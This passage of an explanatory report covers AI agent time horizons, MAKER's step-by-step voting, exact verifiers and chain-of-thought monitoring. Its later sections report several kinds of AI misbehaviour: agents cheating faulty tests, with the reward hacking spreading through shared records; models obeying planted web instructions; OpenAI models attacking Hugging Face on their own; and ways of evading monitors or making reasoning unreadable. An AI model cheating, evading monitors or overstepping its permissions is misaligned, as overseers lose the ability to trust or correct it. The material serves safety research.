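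Equal multiples of the time humans need for a task may also not mean equal gains in AI ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models solved it, then compared that difficulty with the time humans need. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

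Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's did on all 12 measures. The two methods' estimates differ most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes and nearly agree for the strongest models. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship should stay regular beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest old tasks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. If so, the horizon may double every few months without the underlying ability growing exponentially.

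### Whether agents have a half-life

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a constant hazard rate could explain METR's results. Each model would then have a half-life, as a radioactive substance does. A model that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a post that draws on its author's experience at METR, accepts that accumulating errors are part of the explanation, but warns against assuming that an agent's steps are proportional to human time or that the failure rate is constant. The post reports that when the fitted failure rate is allowed to vary, it falls as the task goes on. It gives no figures, but one can check the claim against published horizons. With a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The first two rows below use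 METR's results as relayed by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | A little over 1 hour | About 0.1 |

All three ratios are too low, which is the direction a falling failure rate would produce. A simple formula that lets the rate change is

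P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the human time and h is again the 50% horizon. With k = 1 this is Ord's half-life, and a smaller k means that the hazard rate falls with length. GPT-5's two horizons correspond to k ≈ 0.67, which means that the rate halves each time the task becomes eight times as long. METR tried a curve of this type and found that it predicted held-out results about as well as the usual one.

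The ratios are weak evidence against a constant rate, because failures on easy tasks and noise in the human times both flatten the curve. In the altered record, where Opus 4.6 passes every short task, its ratio rises from about 0.1 to more than 0.22. METR estimates that removing the noise would raise 80% horizons by about 20%. If that correction and the 30% reduction in the 50% horizon both applied to GPT-5, its ratio would be 0.31, almost exactly what a constant rate predicts. The full reduction probably doesn't apply, because it concerns models near the end of METR's range of tasks and GPT-5 was well short of that, but GPT-5's ratio of 0.18 still doesn't refute Ord's hypothesis.

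Repeated attempts at the same task provide a better test. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had the same constant hazard rate, GPT-5 would have a 40% to 63% chance of success at these lengths, and six attempts would all end the same way on only 3% to 7% of tasks, rather than on about two thirds.

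The same pattern holds across METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, every attempt had the same result, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent and success depended only on the model and the task's length. The flat stretch in success rates between 2 and 30 minutes is also hard to reconcile with a half-life. A model with a half-life of 15 minutes should complete 91% of two-minute tasks but only 25% of half-hour tasks.

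Differences between tasks can produce a low ratio even if errors don't accumulate. Suppose that GPT-5 always succeeded on the same 80% of 25-minute tasks and the same half of tasks that take 2 hours 17 minutes, and always failed on the rest. Its ratio would be 0.18, although chance would play no part in any result. The failure rate would also appear to fall with length, as in the earlier example of easy and hard tasks.

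The hazard rate could still be constant within each task. A model might have a rate near zero on familiar problems, a very high one on problems it doesn't understand, and something in between on the third with mixed results. But if so, which task the model faces matters more than its length, and a single half-life doesn't describe any particular task well.

### Delegated research at OpenAI

METR chooses tasks that a program can score. OpenAI has data on less tidy work, the research tasks its staff delegate to coding agents. It published *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents now complete, without human help, 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

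Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so these tasks are not a random sample of their work. If they mainly delegate tasks they expect an agent to complete, the success rate will be higher than it would be for research in general. If they delegate harder tasks as agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. OpenAI reported in September that agents were handling increasingly complex work, which makes the second effect plausible.

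The success charts in OpenAI's September report left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, according to The Rundown AI. If the November figure also leaves them out, and a fifth of all outcomes are uncertain, then the true success rate behind a reported 46% could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

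Results also vary with the kind of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. If both kinds of task had the same constant hazard rate, the coding tasks would have to be almost six times as long to account for this difference. The coding tasks are at least as likely to be harder for reasons other than length.

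### Naam's argument from the gap

A model with a 50% horizon of a working week on METR's tasks should have little trouble with two-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents fail more than half of their two-hour tasks. The writer Naam (2026) concludes from such comparisons, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that METR's chart and forecasts that extend it greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. This matters because the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has described METR's benchmark as the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

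Naam compares 80% horizons, and estimates METR horizons for the models that OpenAI and Google use from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimates for these models are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The estimate for the best model available on 1 September is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons therefore work out to only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

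In an addendum, Naam addresses three objections: that the index may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible.

A lead by Anthropic can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare estimates for the same models, but it could explain part of the larger ratios. The conversion from the index is a weakness because it depends on benchmark scores and METR horizons having the same relationship for models whose horizons are hard to measure directly.

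Impossible tasks could greatly shorten the 80% horizon. Suppose that 15% of delegated tasks can't succeed, perhaps because the agent lacks access to a system or the idea behind an experiment is wrong. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. If the hazard rate on the possible tasks is constant, the impossible ones cut the 50% horizon by about a quarter but the 80% horizon by nearly three quarters. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon, however good the agent was.

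OpenAI's figures fit this account better than they fit a half-life. With a constant hazard rate, agents that complete 80% of 12-minute tasks would complete 50% of tasks lasting about 37 minutes and only 1% to 11% of tasks lasting two to four hours. The agents actually complete 46% of those two-to-four-hour tasks, so they must be failing many short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length.

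How long a task takes also depends on who does it. An OpenAI researcher already knows a project's code and aims, so a task that takes the researcher two hours might take one of METR's contractors a day. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work, and that scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

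Naam is right that METR's horizons don't transfer to research inside a company, and METR agrees. But the ratios of 33 and 41 don't measure an error in METR's chart, because the figures being compared come from different tasks, people and scoring methods. A fixed difference in units would not explain the slower growth inside OpenAI, but a shift towards harder delegated tasks might. Testing that would require giving each new model the same set of internal tasks.

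### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, tested six models on tasks drawn from its staff's work, including the two that lead the index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

A model can therefore lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer expects. The result doesn't show whether task length was the cause, since work on a short task can also miss that standard.

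### Why longer tasks are harder

*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* sets out five possible reasons, and they have different implications for a limit on steps.

Long tasks tend to be less well defined, so they require more judgment or taste. They may also require specialised knowledge, although according to the post, this is unlikely for METR's tasks, since models know the relevant fields well. Neither difficulty depends on the number of steps. A model that lacks the judgment to choose a good experiment would fail even if it carried out every instruction perfectly.

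Two of the other explanations do concern steps. More steps give more chances for a random error, and a long history is less like the texts the model saw in training. The history may also contain the model's own mistakes, which can lead to self-conditioning. The last explanation is that models manage time and resources poorly. Getting the best result from an eight-hour machine learning experiment requires deciding how to divide the remaining time and computing power, but models often persist with a failing approach.

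METR's horizons combine all five. Suppose that GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes and Astra's is 40 hours, a 600-fold increase. The increase could come from a 600-fold drop in the rate of fatal errors per step, but Astra may also take fewer steps for the same work, detect more of its errors, or be able to do many kinds of task that GPT-4 could not have done in any number of attempts. The fact that models always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others suggests that the last of these played a large part.

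The measurements do provide evidence against a low limit on the length of tasks agents can finish. The same post mentions 16-hour tasks that take tens of millions of tokens. Under the constant-error formula, an agent that completes half of its 10-million-token tasks makes about seven fatal errors per 100 million tokens. LeCun's argument that errors make long outputs fail therefore does not hold at the lengths agents now reach, though it may hold at greater ones.

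How far a model can reason unaided is harder to infer. An agent saves its work in files, runs tests and rereads the results, so a week-long task may never require more than a few hundred steps of reasoning at a stretch. A model that can reason reliably only over short stretches could then still have a horizon of a week. Conversely, an agent may fail a two-hour task at OpenAI only because nobody told it about a change to the code. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to lengthen one kind of agentic task while keeping its difficulty the same, count the agent's actions, and record where the first fatal error occurs.

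## Splitting long tasks into short, checkable steps

Catching errors before they spread makes long tasks more manageable. One method, based on theory older than language models, is to split the task into short steps, collect several answers to each step, and carry forward only an answer that wins a vote or passes a check.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Splitting long tasks into short, checkable steps goes back to John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956. Von Neumann considered machines made of gates that each give the wrong output with a fixed probability. In a long chain of such gates, errors accumulate until the output is no better than a coin toss. His remedy is to run three copies of each part and pass on the output that at least two of them share.

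If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The gate that takes the majority can fail too, so the error rate after the vote is

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With ε = 1%, the error rate settles at 1.03%, however many rounds of voting there are. Voting works only if ε is below one sixth. At higher values the error rate climbs towards 50%, even if the copies start out perfect. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) gives the exact threshold for formulas, which are circuits where each gate feeds only one other, when every gate has the same odd number of inputs. The threshold is one sixth for three inputs and about 23% for five.

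The one-sixth figure assumes that the three inputs to every vote should be identical, which isn't true everywhere in a real circuit. Von Neumann's first complete construction needs ε below 0.73%, and each extra step of serial depth triples the number of gates, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates. His second construction works for ε below 1.07%. It replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that should all carry the same signal, and regularly corrects wires that differ from the majority. With gates that fail 0.5% of the time, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. That was impractical in 1952, but the redundancy needed rises slowly with the size of the job. Gacs and Reif (1988) put the total at about n log n unreliable gates for a circuit of n perfect ones.

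Voting among language models is easier in one respect, because ordinary software can count the votes with almost no errors. When ε = 0 in the formula, each round of voting lowers any error rate below 50%.

### MAKER's million moves

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues built a system called MAKER along these lines (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). They tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where Apple researchers had seen reasoning models begin to fail at seven or eight discs. The shortest solution with 20 discs has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

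MAKER calls the model separately for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the discs and a procedure for choosing the next move. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disc, the model should move that disc one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc where it is. The model answers with a move and the resulting position, and the software copies that position into the next prompt. The software leaves out all earlier reasoning, so there is no history of mistakes to cause self-conditioning.

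For each move, the software collects at least three answers. It throws away any that run past 750 tokens or break the required format, and counts the rest as votes. Two votes agree only if both the move and the new position match exactly. The software keeps collecting answers until one has three more votes than any other.

Meyerson and colleagues chose not to repair badly formatted answers because they found that a formatting mistake was often a sign of confused reasoning. Long answers were also more likely to be wrong. The error rate was roughly 1 in 1,000 for answers under about 700 tokens and about 1 in 10 for longer ones.

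MAKER's developers chose a model by measuring error rates on a sample of moves and projecting the cost of the full run. Small models without special training in reasoning did about as well on single moves as more expensive reasoning models. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors, but GPT-4.1 mini was thousands of dollars cheaper than the other proprietary models for the whole job. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, had the lowest projected cost, but the service that hosted it was less dependable. With GPT-4.1 mini, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

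The shortest answer in the first round of voting was 256 tokens long, so three votes per move come to at least about 800 million tokens. Listing the moves alone would take about 10 million.

### Why a lead of three or four votes is enough

Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, and that all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. Voting stops when one answer leads by k. If the right answer wins after j wrong votes, there have been j + k right ones, and the probability of that particular sequence is pʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʲ. Changing every right vote to a wrong one, and every wrong vote to a right one, gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. Its probability is the first one multiplied by ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. Every winning sequence has exactly one such mirror image, so the same factor relates the total probabilities of the two outcomes, and

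P(one step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For s steps in a row, this gives

P(all steps right) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)^(−s).

When k = 1, the first vote decides each step, so the formula reduces to pˢ and errors compound as they would without voting. The table shows the results for the whole 20-disc puzzle when p = 99%.

| Lead required | Errors per move after voting | Chance that every move is right |
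|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

If 1% of votes are wrong, raising the required lead by one makes errors 99 times rarer and requires about one more answer per move. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. MAKER needed a lead of only three because its model was wrong on much less than 1% of moves. A lead of three gives at least a 95% chance of finishing if fewer than about 0.37% of votes are wrong.

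Less accurate models can also finish the puzzle, but at a rising price.

| Chance that a vote is right | Lead needed for a 95% chance of finishing | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

At 50% or below, no lead is enough if the wrong votes all agree.

Voting also depends on short steps. If a model gets 99% of moves right, it will produce an entirely correct list of 1,000 moves about once in 23,000 attempts, so the correct list would hardly ever receive two votes. Solving the puzzle in blocks of 1,000 moves would cost about 17,000 times as much as solving it one move at a time, according to Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula.

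### A given plan and a short memory

The procedure in the prompt can't by itself explain why MAKER succeeded, since the models Apple tested failed at about the same puzzle size with or without the solution algorithm. But it did spare MAKER from having to work out how to divide the puzzle up. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately tested execution rather than insight.

Voting on each step doesn't fix a wrong plan. MAKER's procedure for the Towers of Hanoi works only for an even number of discs. With 19 discs, it would move the tower to the middle peg instead of the last one. The puzzle would remain unsolved even though the voters agreed on all 524,287 moves and every move was legal.

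In a smaller experiment, a version of MAKER split the problems itself. It used some model calls to propose ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems, and others to vote on the proposals. With enough votes, it solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but textbooks describe many ways to break up a multiplication. A research project has no standard division into parts, and a bad division may not become apparent until most of the work is done.

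The Tower of Hanoi also needs very little memory. Twenty discs on three pegs have about 3.5 billion legal positions, so a position takes only 32 bits to record. The current position and the previous move contain all the relevant information about the past. Software tasks can require more context, as GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble with combined bugs suggests. A model call given only one function can break another that is missing from its prompt, and copies of the model given the same prompt will probably vote to approve the change.

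Giving the model the full history at every step would avoid this but would bring back long contexts. It would also require a lot of computation, because doubling the number of steps would quadruple the total amount of text the model has to process.

### When the copies make the same mistake

The voting formula assumes that errors are independent, which was nearly true for MAKER. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1 mini got no move wrong in both runs. If errors in the full run had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when the software accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, but discarding those answers reduced it.

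One move, number 10,241, needed 18 rounds of voting. The position lists the discs on each peg from bottom to top, and some wrong answers came from reading one list in the opposite order. These answers placed disc 13 on that peg as if disc 14 were on top, but the top disc was actually disc 2, so the move was illegal. The two leading wrong answers both contained this move and were counted separately only because they wrote disc 13 at different ends of the list. If they had written it at the same end, their votes would have been combined against the right answer.

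When a wrong answer is more likely than the right one on a given move, extra votes make the right answer less likely to win. If each vote is right 40% of the time and all the wrong votes agree, requiring a lead of three votes picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten picks it less than 2% of the time. One such move in a million is enough to make the run fail. Von Neumann recognized this weakness in the theory and called the assumption of a constant, independent error rate "unrealistic". Without a way to shuffle the wires in a bundle, a machine could store a mistake and keep repeating it.

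Agents that read one another's work are especially likely to fail together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test. When working alone, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents did so anyway, compared with 94% when a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

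Suppose three agents vote on what to pass on, and the majority decides. If each cheats independently 7% of the time, a cheat wins 1.4% of the votes. If all three have read the record and each cheats 94% of the time, a cheat wins 99% of the votes. Majority voting reduces independent errors, but it makes a cheat more likely to be passed on when most agents cheat.

Rejecting a bad answer did not stop it from spreading if it stayed visible in the record. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

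Agents can share a failure without any contact with one another, because a prompt that encourages the failure influences every copy that receives it. When Vaid added a sentence to the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. In a comparison group without that sentence, whose record of teammates' work was empty, 4 of 68 cheated.

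Cheating spread less when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. On a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. With a new agent, the figures were 39% and 32%. This favours MAKER's arrangement, in which voters never see one another's answers and only the winning result moves on. The choice of model also matters, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they measure how easily cheating spreads, not how often it starts in ordinary use.

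### One agent or several at the same cost

MAKER uses extra computation to become more reliable, so its success doesn't show that splitting a task is the best use of a fixed amount of computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five ways of dividing the work among several, using questions that required combining several facts. Each arrangement had the same maximum number of reasoning tokens.

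With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average, while the five team designs answered between 33.3% and 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the best team scored 42.3% and the single agent 42.6%. The teams often beat the single agent only when the limit was 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning.

Tran and Kiela attribute the result to information lost between agents. One agent's message to another summarizes what the first agent read, and a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the original. An ideal reader of the full text would therefore do at least as well as any team that passes messages. Real models read long or messy text imperfectly, so a team can sometimes do better. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the text with random tokens, the single agent still outperformed the teams, but at 70% a team that worked in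 sequence was clearly better.

These results are consistent with MAKER's. The harder set of questions needed only four look-ups, too few for small errors to compound much. None of the teams voted on each look-up, and the models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025.

Whether dividing work among agents helps depends heavily on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design with equal computing budgets. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which the steps constrain one another, every team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Splitting a fixed budget left each agent with too few tokens to reason well.

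Checking also limited errors, which multiplied 17.2 times when teams of agents worked separately with nobody reviewing their results, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator reviewed the work. Adding agents tended to lower the score once a single agent could do more than 45% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in scores, so these figures are poor guides to any particular task. The model did, however, correctly predict the best design for 87% of the configurations it had not seen.

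### Exact verifiers and the Navier–Stokes proof

Voting measures only how much the answers agree. With a verifier that accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, each step needs only one right answer among its attempts. A model that is right 1% of the time would then need 100 attempts per step on average, whereas voting could fail completely. Allowing up to about 1,700 attempts per step would give the model a 95% chance of finishing a million steps. If all the copies make the same mistake, the work stops, but the verifier accepts no wrong answers.

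*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) builds a general theory of error correction around checks that may leave a claim undecided but never certify a false one. It describes MAKER as having the same structure, although MAKER relies on votes, which can certify a false claim.

Mathematics has the best verifiers. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. A proof can therefore be very long without becoming less certain. The checker doesn't test whether the formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask, so someone still has to read that statement and its definitions. Vaid's faulty test had a similar problem, because the software ran it correctly but the test specified the wrong output.

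OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a striking use of such a verifier. The problem is to determine whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI ran groups of agents on an unreleased model, with some groups trying to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others trying to prove that it can break down. About 100 agents first spent roughly 50 hours settling a related question about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.

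The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The proof shows that a fluid at rest can develop infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. Work on the problem used about 130 billion tokens and 2.7 million messages.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result is controversial. But nobody has to trust OpenAI about the mathematics, because anyone can run the checker on the published files, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out.

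Unlike in MAKER, no one gave the agents in this run a procedure or divided the proof into steps in advance. The agents explored different approaches in parallel, and OpenAI's staff used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that succeeded. OpenAI doesn't report what a single agent could have done with the same number of tokens, so it's unclear how much using 10,000 agents helped. The exact check came at the end. The Lean proof shows that errors along the way need not limit the length of an argument when a program can check every line of the final version.

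### What more agents cannot speed up

MAKER can collect the votes on a move in parallel, but it must settle each move before starting the next. If each call takes two seconds, the 20-disc puzzle takes at least 24 days, no matter how many copies of the model vote.

That delay comes from the procedure, not the puzzle. The disc that moves at step n is one more than the number of times 2 divides n, so disc 3 moves at step 12. Each disc always moves round the pegs in the same direction, so an agent can work out the position at any step without following the earlier moves. A thousand agents could each take a different stretch of the solution. The cup game is also easy to divide, since agents can combine swaps in pairs.

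The cellular automaton Rule 110 has no known shortcut of this kind. Agents can split the cells in each row among themselves, but a million rows still take about a million rounds. Most work falls between these cases. If one hour of a ten-hour job has to be done in sequence and the rest divides perfectly, 1,000 agents still need slightly more than an hour.

The same holds for the Navier–Stokes run. If all 10,000 agents wrote at the same speed for the whole 88 hours, each produced about 13 million tokens. A chain of reasoning passed from agent to agent could not have been longer than that either, because each token in it could be written only after the one before it. The other agents could try more ideas and check more results in the 88 hours, but they could not lengthen the chain.

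## Overseeing reasoning and work too long to check in full

Voting works when software can compare the answers, and exact verifiers work when a program can determine whether an answer is correct. Much of the work that people give to agents allows neither, and there is often too much of it to read. OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem. One person reading 300 words a minute without a break would need about 600 years to read that much. Overseers therefore have other models read the reasoning and report anything suspicious, or check only parts of the work.

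### Why hard reasoning should leave a written trace

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything that looks harmful. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or ask a person to look. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues for using such monitors. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute are among its co-authors.

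A model may write its reasoning down because it needs to, or only because it tends to. This tendency has already been useful, because models that cheat in training or obey instructions planted on a web page often say so in their written reasoning, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack". But the tendency could disappear if training rewards shorter reasoning, or if a model learns that someone is reading its reasoning.

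The need to write seems likely to last longer because it comes from the architecture. A transformer can return results to its early layers only as written tokens, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. *Whirlwind Tour of Chain of Thought Literature Relevant to Automating Alignment Research* (sevdeawesome, 2024) had drawn a similar conclusion a year earlier from the theorems about single passes. If AI systems doing research can produce new ideas only by reasoning in text, people can read that text.

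The reasoning may also be more candid than the answers, because reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers does not directly train the reasoning to look harmless. Investigators relied on the models' chains of thought after several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own in July 2026. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading them was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

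### What a model has to write

Korbak and colleagues sum up the argument as the "externalized reasoning property". On sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes. The theorems support the claim about working memory, but only for one kind of difficulty.

Only tasks that need many serial steps force a model to write out its reasoning. A task can also be hard because it requires rare knowledge or good judgment, but those requirements don't force a model to write anything, and neither does a task's length. For example, GPT-6 Astra can often spot sabotage in long records of other agents' work without written reasoning, possibly because it can process a whole record in parallel.

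The theorems also apply only to long enough problems, so a harmful plan short enough to fit in one forward pass could leave no trace. Korbak and colleagues accept this limit, but they think the gravest harms, such as a model secretly copying itself to outside computers, will probably take long planning. However, an agent with access to a company's bank account needs very little reasoning to approve a bad payment.

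No theorem guarantees that the text will be legible. The proofs treat tokens as arbitrary symbols, so the construction for the cup game would still work if the token for the arrangement CBADE were the word "Tuesday". Current models write readable English because they learned from human text, and further training can make their writing less readable. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak notes that models already use some words in idiosyncratic ways, though it is unclear how much this hampers monitoring.

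A chain of thought can also contain everything a calculation needs without stating its purpose. For example, a list of cup arrangements is enough to find the final one, but it doesn't show why anyone wants to know it. Any text the model reads back can serve as working memory, including files, code and messages to other agents, so a monitor has to read these too.

### Testing whether the writing is necessary

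*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) credits Scott Emmons and colleagues with showing that on hard enough tasks, models need written reasoning to do the computation, so the reasoning reveals what they are doing. Their main result is the title of their 2025 study, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

The simplest way to test whether a model needs its written reasoning is to have it attempt the task without writing any. If a model solves a task 90% of the time with a chain of thought and never without one, it needs the text. If it still succeeds 80% of the time without it, it usually does not need the text. Testers can also alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. If the answer rarely changes, the text probably did little to produce it.

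These tests can overstate how much a model depends on written reasoning. Filler text can improve answers given without written reasoning, so testers who leave it out may underestimate what the model can do in a single pass. A low score isn't always reassuring, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time without written reasoning has a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts.

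*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) treats such measurements as a necessary part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The developer would have to show that the model cannot cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone, and would also have to keep the model's reasoning readable.

Other tests examine the text directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes scores for legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning includes everything needed to reach the answer). Researchers can also have a model misbehave in a simulated setting and count how often a monitor notices. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, presents a broad set of evaluations built at OpenAI that change the model's situation,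 examine its process or look for a property of its output. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone.

### The dispute over Astra

In September 2026, a report that Astra used recurrent depth alarmed many safety researchers. Critics call a model's reasoning in vectors that people cannot read "neuralese". *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

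Kahn reports that several critics worried less about Astra than about other companies copying its technique and extending it until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Greenblatt also worried that OpenAI could easily increase the number of loops. He asked whether the company could readily run Astra at much greater depth, whether the model's hidden reasoning had improved faster than the trend, and whether the design made it natural to add far more depth in the next model.

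OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied within hours that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". His figure of at most twice GPT-4's depth implies that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. He added that monitoring was becoming harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and that strengthening it was a core goal of OpenAI's research. Korbak, who had by then joined OpenAI, wrote that the day a leading company trained an unmonitorable model would be among the darkest of the current AI era, and that this day had not yet come.

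People on both sides, including Pachocki, Korbak, Greenblatt and another prominent critic, Daniel Kokotajlo, had co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It asks developers to publish monitorability results, and to justify the decision in the system card if they deploy a model whose architecture makes its reasoning unreadable. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that the EU's code of practice has developers file such a justification with the EU's AI Office.

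Pachocki's figure changed some minds. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project had called the report "very bad if true". He now welcomed what looked like a minor increase in depth, but urged companies to go no further. Greenblatt replied that the figure was still compatible with a dial.

OpenAI has the better argument about Astra itself. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out that a looped model is no harder to monitor than an ordinary model of the same depth. With a fixed number of loops, Astra also still has to write out intermediate steps on long enough serial problems if TC0 and NC1 differ. But extra depth lets a model solve longer problems before it has to write out any steps, and the critics' fear about later models does not depend on what Astra can do today.

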